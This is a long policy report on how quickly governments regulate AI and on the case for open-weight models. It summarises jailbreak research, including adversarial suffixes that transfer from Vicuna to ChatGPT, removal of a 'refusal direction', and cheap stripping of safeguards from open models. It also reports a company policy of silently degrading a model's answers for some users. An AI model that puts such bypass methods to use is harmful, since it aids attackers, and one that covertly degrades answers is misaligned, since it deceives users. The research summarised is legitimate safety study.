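Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added its main duties that July, after the experts had recommended more transparency and incident reporting. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

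New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, the legislature passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Of the 22 months from introduction to effect, six fall between the vote and the signature, and another twelve between the signature and the effective date.

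Both states have each developer write its own safety plan, so they did not have to wait for technical standards as the EU did with its high-risk rules. California could therefore bring its duties into force three months after the law was signed. The weakness is that a company can comply with an unambitious plan, as long as it publishes the plan and keeps to it. SB 1047 would have required more, and it failed largely because people disagreed about how much more was reasonable.

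### China's fast start

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023, less than a month after the Chinese company Baidu presented its competitor to ChatGPT. The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that July. They took effect on August 15, just over four months after the draft.

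Counting from the release of ChatGPT makes China look quicker than it was, because it already had related rules and laws. On November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Chinese regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other machine-made text, images and sound. Officials had been working on those rules since at least January of that year. China also had recent laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the interim measures are based on them.

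China's regulator relaxed its April draft within about three months, after roughly a month of public comment. The draft required everything a chatbot wrote to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempts companies and laboratories that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public.

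China's measures serve the state's control of information as much as public safety. Services must uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, which in practice works like pre-market approval. Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, and the regulator reported that 302 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024. The drawback of this early control for Chinese users is that their chatbots avoid forbidden subjects.

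China's next steps were slower. The regulator published draft rules on labelling AI-made content in September 2024, issued the final version in March 2025 and applied it from September 1, 2025. Nearly six months of that year was time for companies to adapt to the final text. Services must give such content a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's data. A compulsory technical standard for making the labels took effect on the same day as the rules. The EU did not manage to have standards ready in time for its high-risk rules, though it is far easier to specify how to label a picture than how to score a job application fairly.

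Even China has struggled to produce a general AI law. Its cabinet, the State Council, put one on its legislative plan in 2023 but had sent no draft to the legislature two years later. A one-party government still has to decide what such a law should contain.

### Britain tests but does not regulate

Britain decided early to understand frontier models before regulating them. In March 2023 its government published a policy paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, and proposed no new law. The next month it announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

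The institute was soon testing models before the public could use them. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and that autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version before it went on sale. By December 2025 the British institute had evaluated more than 30 leading models. Britain has kept up with the companies better than almost any other government, measured by how early it first tests a new model.

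But the AI Security Institute depends on companies to give it access to their models, and if it finds a danger, it can warn the company and ministers but cannot forbid the release. Similarly, a crash-test laboratory can give a car one star out of five, but only a regulator can keep the car off the road. The institute's work shortens recognition lag but not the decision and application lags.

British governments have deliberately put off binding rules on AI. Shortly before hosting the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That lack of understanding is one half of Collingridge's dilemma, and a reasonable ground for waiting a year or two.

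Lack of knowledge is a weaker reason to delay legislation once the tests have begun to supply that knowledge. Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had published no bill by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration.

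### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, took the fastest binding measure in the table, though it had no special expertise in AI. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

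The leak prompted the order, but the Garante also found that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no apparent legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. It added that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and that nothing stopped young children from using it. The GDPR already covered all of this. The Garante gave OpenAI until the end of April to make changes.

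OpenAI made enough changes, including a new check on users' ages, to restore the service on April 28. These changes were useful but limited to what OpenAI could do in a month. The harder question of whether a company may train a model on personal data from the open internet at all took much longer. The Garante concluded its investigation in December 2024, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

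In early 2023 every data-protection authority in the EU had the same law and faced the same chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI had no European headquarters yet, so any of them could have acted alone. Only Italy's authority, the Garante, blocked the service. The others set up a joint task force, which published its first report in May 2024. Coordinating may have been wise, since 27 conflicting orders would have helped nobody, but neither their legal powers nor the speed of the technology can explain why the others did not act when Italy did.

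The Garante moved faster still in January 2025, when it blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek within days of its becoming popular. Italians could no longer officially get the app, but DeepSeek had published the weights of the model behind it, so they could still download the model and run it themselves.

### Unable or unwilling?

A government may try to write a rule and fail to finish it in time, or it may decide that it does not want the rule. Both look like delay from outside, but more staff and simpler procedures would help only a government that is trying to write the rule.

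Many of the delays in these cases began with a refusal to act. Newsom refused a finished bill in September 2024, and Trump refused a finished order in May 2026. British ministers promised a law and then held it back. The Trump administration is the clearest example, because it could block two frontier models within days of a release while telling other developers that they needed no licence. Its staff, budget and procedures had not changed in the ten days between the order and the letter.

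Existing powers also explain much of the difference in speed. Officials in Italy, China and the United States who acted within 15 months of ChatGPT's release all used laws already in force, while legislators in California and New York had to pass new ones. But existing powers speed up action only if officials choose to use them, as the other European data-protection authorities showed in 2023.

The quickest measures came from a single regulator or a president, while the slower state laws had to pass two chambers and satisfy a governor. But concentrated power also lets its holder remove a safeguard quickly. The order of 2023, its revocation, the abandoned signing and the Anthropic letter all came from the American presidency. If the holder of that power does not want regulation, a second rule-maker such as California may be the only one that acts.

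Unwillingness does not explain every delay, however. The Commerce Department was trying to finish its reporting rule in 2024 and ran out of time. Congress is harder to classify, since many of its members want a law but cannot agree on one. A refusal can also be a response to fast-moving technology. Newsom thought SB 1047 would regulate the wrong models, and Sunak thought it was too early to know what to write into law. Trump's worry about losing the lead is also partly about how fast AI is improving, because a country that expects slow progress has less to fear from a year's delay.

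Technical difficulty played a small part in these cases mainly because governments avoided it. California lets developers write their own safety plans, China dropped its demand for accurate chatbots, and Lutnick's letter banned a group of users without defining a safe model. The cases therefore show that governments can quickly require disclosure, labels or a shutdown, but they are much weaker evidence that a government could quickly write a sound standard for how safe a frontier model must be. The American threshold for hacking ability may come closest, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it picks out the right models.

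## What is the case for open, decentralised development?

The best-known advocates of open AI development are mainly concerned with who can check the models, who holds power over them and how people defend themselves, and say little about the speed of regulators. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, set out many of their arguments in July 2023, in reply to a proposal that governments set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps license them.

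### More people looking for faults

A company that builds a model has a limited number of testers and a commercial incentive not to find problems. If it publishes the weights, thousands of outsiders with different expertise can look for what it missed. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compares this to computer security, where specialists distrust any protection that depends on keeping a design secret. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, also expect a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits to uncover more risks than a few licensed firms.

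LeCun (2023) made a similar case to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing its Llama models, so his argument suited his employer. He also said that not every model should be open.

Some important safety findings needed open weights. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used the weights of Vicuna, a small open model, to calculate how each change to a prompt affected how likely the model was to answer a dangerous request. This produced strings of apparent gibberish that made Vicuna comply. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers did not have.

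A year later, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and found that one pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether a model refused a request. Removing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The work showed how shallow the models' safety training was, but it also gave everyone an easy way to undo it.

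Companies can give outsiders deep access to a model without publishing its weights. The US government's testers found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent that way. But the company chooses who gets access and may control what they can report, as METR found at Anthropic. Open weights let outsiders study a model independently of the company.

Openness does not guarantee that anyone will find a fault. The Heartbleed flaw in a widely used open-source encryption library went unreported for about two years, until 2014, even though programmers could read the code line by line. Nobody can read billions of model weights that way, and many developers who publish weights do not release their training data.

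The Vicuna result also suggests that researchers can learn a good deal about closed frontier models by studying much weaker open ones. Scrutiny is therefore a strong argument for publishing some capable models. It less clearly requires publishing the most capable ones, unless the dangerous behaviour appears only in them.

### Keeping power out of a few hands

Howard's central argument is that requiring AI companies to guarantee their models' safety would concentrate power. The maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A government that insists on this guarantee would push companies to offer the public only a restricted service, while their own staff keep the full model. Those staff could study it, modify it and use it to build a better one, which would increase their lead. Others who want power would then have reason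 to steal the model or take over the company. Howard adds that a board able to license frontier models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

A dispute in June 2026 made this worry more concrete. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected to the secrecy. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks the deeper problem was Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. Konwinski says that good intentions are not a system of government, but does not doubt that the people who run the leading labs have them.

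In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Howard responded that a lab that wants to slow AI research should stop using its own best model for that research. He does not want a slowdown himself, and would open up self-improving AI to as many people as possible.

LeCun worries more about information. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, he warned in a 2026 speech at the United Nations that if people get what they read through a handful of American and Chinese assistants, the companies behind them will shape and narrow opinion, culture and language. An article from Chatham House, the British think tank, argues that only decentralising access to AI and its use can reduce the concentration of power.

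The danger is real, but publishing weights only partly addresses it. Suppose a company with a million AI chips publishes its best model, and a university with a hundred chips downloads it. Both have the same model, but the company can run ten thousand times as many copies, and it can start training the next model while the university cannot. The university does gain important protection, since nobody can cut off its access or secretly worsen its copy. Competition law, outside audits and public funding for computing power could also limit the company's power without requiring it to publish a dangerous model. However, these measures need a capable government, which could also abuse concentrated power.

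### Defenders with the same tools

If everyone has a powerful model, far more people will use it to protect than to attack, because most people are not criminals. Howard asks whether readers would feel safer if the world's leading experts on computer security and biological weapons could all study AI with the best models, or if only a few people at one company could.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has developed the idea furthest. He introduced it in a November 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his position d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technology, but favouring inventions that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority.

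Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy, people either fight until the strongest takes control or accept a protector who never gives up power. He therefore wants better defences against the main ways a hostile AI, or a person using one, could do great harm: for hacking, secure software; for engineered diseases, clean indoor air and quick vaccines; and for mass persuasion, tools that help people judge what is true.

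This is not a general argument for publishing weights. Buterin criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who neglect defence. He writes that their approach may prevent one group from ruling everyone, but leaves a constant risk of catastrophe where attack has the advantage.

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends partly on how quickly each can use what they learn. Suppose everyone gains access on the same day to a model that can find a flaw in hospital software. Criminals need 3 days to turn the flaw into a working attack. The software's maker needs 10 days to write a fix, and hospitals need another 60 to install it. Patients' records are therefore exposed from day 3 to day 70, a total of 67 days.

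If AI cuts the time for writing the repair from ten days to one, the exposure falls only to 58 days, because hospitals still install updates at their old pace. If instead the maker and the hospitals get the model 30 days before the criminals do, the exposure falls to 37 days. In this example, getting the model first helps defenders more than using it to write repairs faster. A developer can give defenders a head start and publish the weights afterwards, but it has to keep the model closed until then.

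Attackers have a greater advantage in biology. A person who releases a dangerous virus needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to make a vaccine and give it to billions of people. Buterin favours better ventilation because it would work against many viruses without anyone having to identify them first, but refitting the world's buildings would take decades.

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that there may not be enough time to build all these defences. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, someone also has to slow the dangerous work. His preferred answer is legal liability for people who use, supply or develop AI, and perhaps for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks.

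If that were not enough, Buterin would support the capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, signed an approval each week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its army. He regards both ideas as stopgaps, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. Still, his emergency plan relies on bodies with more control over AI than any regulator now has.

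Howard assumed that transformative artificial general intelligence was a long way off, and his essay cites an estimate that the chance of it arriving by 2043 is below 1%. Progress over the past two years makes that estimate a poor basis for policy.

### Models that fit local needs

People who hold a model's weights can adapt it without asking permission. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists four freedoms that truly open AI gives its users: to use, study, modify and share it. A hospital whose AI note-taker mishears one doctor's accent could retrain it on that doctor's voice and keep the recordings in the building. Retraining would use the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could collect. Most countries cannot afford to build a large language model of their own, so adapting someone else's may be their only realistic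 way to control one.

Open development lets other developers correct a mistake that would otherwise affect every user. In the chapter's example, Meta's Llama 2 refused to give a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo" because it treated the request as a safety risk. Other developers produced a version called Llama 2 Uncensored, which supplied the recipe. But that version has also lost refusals that matter. The chapter cites an estimate by the research group Palisade that removing the safeguards costs about $200 even for the biggest model.

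Adapting a model's values is harder than removing its safeguards. In AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, which LeCun advises, researchers trained models further on material from particular cultures. The models' answers to surveys about values changed, but their behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. This is one early result, and it concerns culture rather than practical skills such as recognising an accent. It suggests that a country could adapt a foreign model and wrongly conclude from its survey answers that it behaves in line with local values.

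### Mistakes that stay small

If everyone relies on one developer, its mistakes affect everyone. Howard warns of a "single point of failure", and Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a monoculture. For example, if every bank uses the same model to judge loan applications, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be turned down everywhere. If banks used different models, that person could try another bank.

Regulators make mistakes, and open weights limit what their orders can do. The June 2026 order against Anthropic left American customers without two models. If the weights of those models had been open, people who had already downloaded them would have kept their copies. Open weights would weaken a justified order just as much as a mistaken one.

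However, openness does not automatically produce variety. In his Senate testimony, LeCun said he hoped an open model would become an industry standard, instead of dozens of companies each building their own. Thousands of adapted versions of that standard could share its hidden faults. Even separately built models can share weaknesses, as Zou and colleagues found when attack strings calculated on Vicuna also worked on ChatGPT.

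Variety can also increase the risk. Suppose a model is too dangerous to publish, and each developer who holds it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If ten developers hold it and decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Having many developers is an advantage when a mistake mainly hurts the customers of the company that made it, as with loans, but a disadvantage when one release could endanger everyone.

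### Who builds the open models?

Several of these arguments depend on open development also being decentralised, but large companies train the leading open-weight models. On the AI Alliance's website for Project Tapestry, LeCun acknowledges that a few companies and regions still control the infrastructure, data and design decisions behind these models, and that most of the world downloads them while almost no one shapes how they are made.

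The main reason is cost. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Buterin cites a much lower figure of $6 million for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, but that covers only the final training run, not staff, earlier experiments or chip purchases. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, Meta used 16,384 data-centre chips to train the largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $410 million.

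Konwinski proposes a "research commons", in which universities, companies, governments and donors would pay for shared computing power and give researchers access to advanced models. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest labs, but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to ideas the labs overlook. Such a commons would decentralise the choice of research topics more than the ownership of computers, and somebody would still have to decide who could use them.

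### Training across scattered computers

A more radical solution is to train models on computers owned by many different people. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from large companies spreading one training run across several of their own data centres. Those companies still control the model, even though the training happens in several places.

The main obstacle to decentralised training is communication between chips. In a data centre, chips exchange updates at every training step over very fast connections. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 with updates at every step would take about 5,000 years over ordinary home connections.

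Researchers have found two main ways around this. In one, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for a while, then shares a compressed summary of the changes. Participants training Covenant-72B shared their changes after every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). In the other, used for Pluralis-8B, developers split the model into seven stages so that each participant holds only one, which fits on a much smaller machine.

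| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Approximate operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with at least eight advanced data-centre chips |
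| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable graphics card |

The operations column uses the same rule of thumb as the earlier calculation for the EU's threshold. Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs, used about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that a run training a still larger model, with 100 billion parameters, had reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. That run was at an early stage at the time of the report.

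These projects are impressive engineering. Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, while participants joined and left hundreds of times. The run was 63% as efficient as a comparable one in a data centre. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a widely used test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B. But Meta had released that model in July 2023, almost three years earlier.

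The projects are also less decentralised than they appear. Covenant-72B's organisers expected each participant to have eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are far more powerful than a home computer. A single program controlled entry to Pluralis-8B, checking participants' software and assigning them a part of the model. Pluralis-8B's designers also want to ensure that no participant has the complete weights, so that the network can keep the model's value for its contributors. A model trained that way would be produced in a decentralised way, but outsiders could not download it.

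Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier runs. Their computing power was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely within the decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

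Decentralised networks could train powerful models. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is twice the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and roughly the scale of GPT-4. Regulators who rely on monitoring large data centres may eventually miss models of that size.

Project Tapestry is trying a version for institutions. In its first result, published on September 1, 2026, organisations at four sites in India, Australia and the United States kept their data in place and trained shared models by exchanging only weights. The results were about a third worse when the sites combined their work half as often, and the Indian site, which had more computing power, finished before it had gained much from the Australian site's training. The AI Alliance describes the plan as decentralised contribution with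 "centralized technical integration". A frontier-scale attempt would come in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the money and chips are available.

### When decentralisation fails

Even if scattered groups could gather enough chips, they would have to agree on how to use them. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* examines proposals from activists who want communities to own small, specialised AI models instead of large commercial ones. The institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, asks who would count as the community, since "everyone affected by a hiring program" has no boundaries the way a village does. The people who attend community meetings would mostly be activists, academics and professionals, so a small organised group could take over.

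Somebody would also have to pay for the computers, set common technical standards and settle disputes about data. The Cosmos Institute doubts that communities could do this by voluntary agreement, because they lack the money, skills and legal authority. It borrows Karl Marx's argument against the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that changing who owns production does not decentralise it if the process needs centralisation.

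Covenant-72B is a partial counterexample. Its organisers used a blockchain, a shared public record, to coordinate strangers and reward them for useful work, while an automatic validator tested each contribution and rejected bad ones. This solved a narrow problem, because a computer can measure whether a contribution improves a model's predictions. Such measurements can't settle whether the model should answer questions about viruses.

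The Cosmos Institute wants professional bodies, insurers and public buyers to limit how people use AI, but concedes that these checks, however many there are, cannot undo the concentration of frontier development. It does not conclude that the largest labs should do as they like.

### From slow regulators to open development

None of the five arguments for openness depends on how fast regulators work. Slow regulation is a reason for open development only if dispersed developers and users correct harms faster than regulators do.

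Konwinski comes closest to stating this premise when he writes that "safety is error correction" and that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He does not measure how quickly they did so. Two of his examples also weaken the case for replacing regulators, because medicine and aviation combine open criticism with strict pre-market approval, and aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

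Open-source software offers better evidence. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free compression tool, and found that someone had hidden code in it for breaking into computers. Within days of his warning, distributors withdrew the affected versions, most of which had not yet reached ordinary users. No regulator could have written a rule that quickly. But openness also helped the attacker, who had spent more than two years contributing to the project to win its maintainer's trust.

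Fake nudes are a less encouraging case. The creator of DeepNude withdrew the app in 2019, within days of the first press reports, but copies kept circulating. Regulators were very slow to ban such apps, and dispersed developers did not solve the problem in the meantime.

In the two cases, the people holding the faulty copies wanted different things. Computer owners were glad to remove a program that exposed them to attack, so a warning was enough. People who used DeepNude to humiliate women did not want a safer version. Dispersed correction is therefore likely to be fast for faults that trouble the user, such as a note-taker's errors, but weak against deliberate misuse that harms other people.

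The premise also leaves out closed developers, who can correct faults without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, and the fix reached every user because the company ran the system itself. The case for openness therefore requires dispersed actors to correct faults faster than companies like OpenAI, as well as faster than regulators. They may do so when a company ignores or hides a fault, and the argument from outside scrutiny is most useful in those cases.

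Slow regulation can be a reason for caution about publishing a model's weights, because regulators can still enforce a late rule on a closed model but not on copies people have already downloaded.

Howard's programme also needs regulators. He would regulate how models are used but not how they are developed, with legal liability for harm, disclosure when AI controls sensitive equipment, and special rules for high-risk applications. He praises the EU's AI Act for its high-risk rules, but these have been among the slowest parts of the Act to implement.

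## Can a model be governed after its weights are released?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over the copies others download. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in a July 2026 post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that for models with dangerous capabilities this creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

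Some safeguards, such as filters and account bans, run on the developer's servers and are not part of the released weights. Others, such as refusing dangerous requests, are trained into the model, but people who have the weights can often remove them. Nobody keeps a register of downloaded models, so the developer usually doesn't know who has a copy and can't contact them directly if it finds a fault.

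Governments can still act against people who misuse copies of a released model and against companies that help them. However, they have to do it without the developer's help, and often after the harm has occurred.

### How far behind are open models?

The best open models trail the best closed ones, so a dangerous capability usually appears first in a model its developer can still control. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by taking an open model's score on a general index of AI capability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

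Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months in October, using an Epoch AI index built from cybersecurity tests. The top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April. They add that some scores are based on only a few tests.

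In July, AISI estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

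These figures depend on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Barry's figure also runs to October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, when that model was roughly five months behind.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so public results probably make open models look better than they are. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Three months is therefore a reasonable current estimate of the overall gap between public models, but near the short end of the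 range.

### How much does distillation explain?

Chinese companies make the leading open models, and American officials say these companies have kept up largely through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve a model from Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal and that developers elsewhere use it too. But OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using their models' answers to build competitors.

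In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Caixin Global (2026), their advisory alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that Beijing was "likely" aware of this. CyberScoop reported that the advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

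An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected a similar accusation about Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

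The answer affects how much governments can rely on the gap. If distillation is the main cause, American companies could lengthen the gap by detecting and blocking it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects better detection to weaken companies that depend on distillation.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence against that view. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. In Raschka's data, the gap at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot built the new model on the old one and may have used answers collected earlier, so one release cannot settle the matter. Distillation clearly helps developers catch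 up, but nobody outside the companies can say how many months it saves them.

### A rule that arrives ten months late

Suppose that on January 1 a closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks, and an agency starts work on a rule the same day. If the rule takes 401 days, the median for major American rules, it takes effect on February 6 of the following year. An open model with the same ability is released on April 1, three months after the closed model gained it. Its weights have been public for about ten months by the time the rule takes effect.

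| Gap between closed and open models | Basis for the gap | Time the weights are public before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 11 months |
| 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 | 10 months |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for 2026, to May | 9 months |
| 6½ months | Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity | Nearly 7 months |
| 9 months | Private tests in *How far behind are open models?* | 4 months |

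The rule is late in every row. It would come first only if the gap were longer than 13 months or the agency worked much faster than usual.

The sum understates the agency's delay in some ways, because it assumes that officials notice the capability at once and already have the legal power to act. A strict AI rule would also probably take longer than the median. In other ways the sum overstates the problem. Officials who test models before release could start earlier, and a legislature can write a general duty before anyone builds the model it will cover. Hospitals also have some legal protection during the ten months, because breaking into their networks is already a crime.

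More important, exposure to an open model continues after the rule takes effect, because copies made in April still work in February. A rule that binds only developers comes too late for that model, whether the delay is ten months or ten days.

### What does a release add?

A late rule matters less if the released model poses little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what would exist without the model. A model that explains how to pick a lock poses almost none if people can learn the same thing from a library book.

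To assess marginal risk, researchers name a specific misuse, establish what people can already do with existing tools, and measure how much more they can do with the new model. They also have to assess how well existing defences would work against that misuse. A test that shows only that a model can write malicious code does not measure marginal risk, because it has no baseline for comparison.

An American government test from July 2026 comes close to such an assessment, though it does not use the term. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, compared Z.ai's earlier open model with closed American ones. The strongest closed models were already better at turning known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of this skill, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 41%, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 57%.

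But CAISI had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. When CAISI checked GLM-5.2 on ten tasks of the same kind, the model never refused. The release probably added little to AI's cybersecurity capabilities but made more of them available to attackers.

The result therefore depends on the baseline, and each release raises the baseline for the next. Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented a month after GLM-5.2's release, scored 32% on the same test, according to CAISI. A regulator who compares each release only with the one before could approve five in a row that each add ten percentage points, even though together they add fifty.

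GLM-5.3 has become the main test of how much harm such models cause in practice. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They judge that it significantly increases the capabilities available to attackers and that defenders can benefit too. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.

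Lambert (2026) takes a calmer view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He had argued that if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become an open model in April, there would have been more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible effect. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", then followed. Lambert largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for what is coming.

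The October disclosures are weak evidence for either side, because people often report flaws so that others can fix them, and a rise in disclosures may reflect the work of defenders. A count of successful attacks would be more useful, but victims often don't report them, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used.

### Using the gap to prepare

If open models will match today's best closed models within months, defenders can use those months, which AISI calls "preparation time". This doesn't require anyone to stop an open release, so it appeals to governments that cannot control foreign developers.

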